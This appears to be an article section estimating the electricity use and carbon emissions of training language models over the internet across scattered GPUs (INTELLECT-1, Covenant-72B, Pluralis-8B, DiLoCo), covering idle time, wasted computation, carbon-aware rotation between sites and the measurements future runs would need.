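On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, between Meta's LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and LLaMA-13B (46.9%). All three were trained on a trillion tokens. INTELLECT-1 did worse than both on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above LLM360 K2 and Llama 2 70B, which both scored about 65.5%, but it scored below both on HellaSwag. These models are competitive with centrally trained ones of similar size and training length. The scores can't be used to measure how much the slow network reduced quality, because the developers used different training texts.

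Pluralis-8B allows a more controlled comparison. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on the same data in a cluster, and the reference had slightly lower error. However, it ran for less than half as many steps. It also used the compressed design and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable participants but not any error added by the low-communication methods.

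### Whose GPUs did the work

INTELLECT-1 used H100 servers that 30 companies and individuals provided, in up to eight data centres. Lidin and colleagues don't say whether participants in Covenant-72B owned or rented their B200s, but a server with eight of them can draw about 14 kilowatts, more than many homes can supply. Neither run avoided the need for data-centre cooling. As with sahajBERT, they could have saved manufacturing emissions only if someone bought fewer new machines as a result.

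Even then, the saving for INTELLECT-1 would have been small. On the average US grid, 130 megawatt-hours would emit about 50 tonnes of CO2e. At the Allen Institute's figure of 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, the training run's share of the emissions from manufacturing its GPUs comes to about 1.5 tonnes.

Pluralis-8B came closest to training on home computers. Pluralis admitted only consumer and workstation cards and one data-centre card, the L40S. Of the 330 contributed machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards. But the typical machine had 504 GB of memory, whereas a gaming computer usually has 32 or 64 GB, so many contributors were probably using servers, perhaps rented ones. By the end of the run, the L40S was the most common card.

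Pluralis' own GPUs, which were in a data centre, also did most of the computation. They ran the first and last stages alone. In each middle stage, about twelve contributors together processed 16 of the roughly 41 texts the run handled each second, or about two fifths. The middle stages hold 20 of the model's 32 layers, so contributors did roughly a quarter of the total computation.

Reinforcement learning may suit scattered GPUs better, because the machines that generate attempts at problems send back only text, although they need to download new parameters from time to time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model that Prime Intellect trained this way. Generating attempts used 87% of the electricity in post-training Olmo 3's largest reasoning model, so most of that work could run over slow connections.

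### What waiting costs

While a GPU waits for the network, its server still draws power and uses up part of its working life. When switched on but idle, BLOOM's servers drew 37% of the power they used for training.

The next table applies that 37% to the hypothetical run from the beginning, in which a GPU and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, the PUE is 1.2 and manufacturing adds 25 grams per hour. The last row corresponds to the 2.5-fold slowdown that Diskin and colleagues measured on slow connections.

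| Share of time computing | Electricity per hour of computing (kWh) | Emissions on a 30-gram grid (g) | Emissions on a 400-gram grid (g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.20 | 61 | 505 |
| 96% | 1.22 | 63 | 513 |
| 83% | 1.29 | 69 | 546 |
| 40% | 1.87 | 118 | 809 |

INTELLECT-1's delays would have added between 2% and 13% to its emissions. If GPUs wait 60% of the time, emissions rise by 60% on the more carbon-intensive grid and nearly double on the clean one, where manufacturing makes up a larger share of the total. The calculation assumes that nobody else uses the GPU while it waits. A home computer that its owner would have left on anyway adds almost no emissions while waiting.

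Computing time can also be wasted. Covenant-72B had an average of 24.4 active participants, but the organisers' software used the updates of only 16.9, because it kept some participants in reserve and rejected updates that looked faulty or copied. If all the active participants were really training, the run used 44% more GPU time than its accepted updates required, a far greater waste than the 5.5% of time spent on exchanges. However, some participants may have submitted copied work, which takes little electricity.

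The Pluralis-8B run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak computing capacity as a cluster of H100s. Its GPUs also had a lower peak speed per watt. The fastest card in the run, the RTX PRO 6000, peaks at 504 trillion operations per second and is rated at up to 600 watts, while the H100 reaches 989 trillion at 700 watts. At those ratings, RTX PRO 6000s would use about 2.7 times as much electricity per token as the H100s. The true ratio may be lower because cards draw less than their rated power while waiting, but the extra electricity would probably still outweigh any saving on cooling.

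### Extra training to reach the same result

Training in many places at once can also require more computing to reach the same quality. Douillard and colleagues tested this with a model of 150 million parameters, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Method | Computing | Time | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight sites, exchange after every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
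| Eight sites, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One site, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary parallel training with the same amount of computing, so that comparison shows no penalty. But a single site that trained for eight times as long did better than DiLoCo. If each doubling of that site's training reduces perplexity by the same proportion, it would have matched DiLoCo's perplexity of 15.02 with about 5.2 times the original computing. DiLoCo used 8 times the original, or roughly 50% more than the single site would have needed. A developer in a hurry wouldn't wait eight times as long, so the fairest comparison depends on how many machines the alternative run would use.

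More participants can make this worse. In the same experiments, training across 64 sites instead of 8 used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models to lose less when sites average their parameters, but they tested no models above 400 million parameters.

Some of these losses occur even on a fast network. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues, 2025) reports the electricity used to train an image classifier in one cluster. Going from one GPU to 256 raised the GPUs' total consumption from 17.6 to 20.3 kilowatt-hours. The classifier's error rate also rose from about 28% to 42%, because each step averaged over too many images. An internet run should therefore be compared with a cluster run that reaches the same quality, even if the two take different amounts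 of computing.

### Following clean power across sites

A training run spread over several sites could in principle move to wherever electricity is cleanest at the time. DiLoCo tolerates such changes reasonably well. When Douillard and colleagues varied the number of sites during training, the model's final quality depended on the total amount of computing and very little on when it took place.

The main drawback of rotating training between sites is that hardware sits idle. Suppose three sites take turns, each working for the eight hours a day when its electricity emits 100 grams per kilowatt-hour. Each site's electricity averages 550 grams in the other hours and 400 over the whole day. The run needs three times as many GPUs as it would at one site working all day. If the GPUs last the same number of years, manufacturing emissions rise from 25 to 75 grams per hour of computing.

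| Arrangement | Electricity (g) | Manufacture (g) | Total per hour of computing (g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site, all day, 400 g/kWh | 480 | 25 | 505 |
| Three sites in turn, switched off between shifts | 120 | 75 | 195 |
| Three sites in turn, left idling between shifts | 608 | 75 | 683 |
| One site, all day, 30 g/kWh | 36 | 25 | 61 |

Moving the work saves emissions only if the operators switch the servers off between shifts. Following clean power then outweighs the extra 50 grams of manufacturing emissions if it lowers the carbon intensity of the electricity used by more than 42 grams per kilowatt-hour. Staying on a grid that is always clean is better still. If other customers use the GPUs between shifts, no extra hardware is needed, but their jobs then run on the dirtier electricity. Total emissions then fall only if some of the power available in the clean hours would otherwise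 go to waste.

Starting a shift also takes time. When a server joined INTELLECT-1, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model, so three handovers a day would pause training for a total of one and a half to three hours. A GPU joining Pluralis-8B needed 500 steps, or about seven hours, before its work counted. A site that ran for only eight hours a day under that procedure would contribute for about one hour a day.

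### What a run would have to log

The reports on INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B give no metered electricity figures, so all the energy estimates for them here rest on hardware ratings or on measurements of other machines. To show whether internet training lowers emissions, a future run would have to record:

- power at the socket for each machine, and what it draws without the training job
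- hours spent computing, waiting and joining, and the work that the organisers discarded
- each machine's location, so that analysts can apply the local grid's hourly carbon intensity
- data sent and received, and the type of connection
- the age and owner of the hardware, what it would otherwise have done, and whether anyone bought it for the run
- the electricity that a cluster needs to train the same design on the same data to the same quality

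Pluralis collected data on GPU utilisation and bandwidth from every contributor during the run. GPUs can usually report their power draw too, so the company's software could collect that with little extra work. Measuring power at the socket would require a meter, and only the owners know why they bought their machines.
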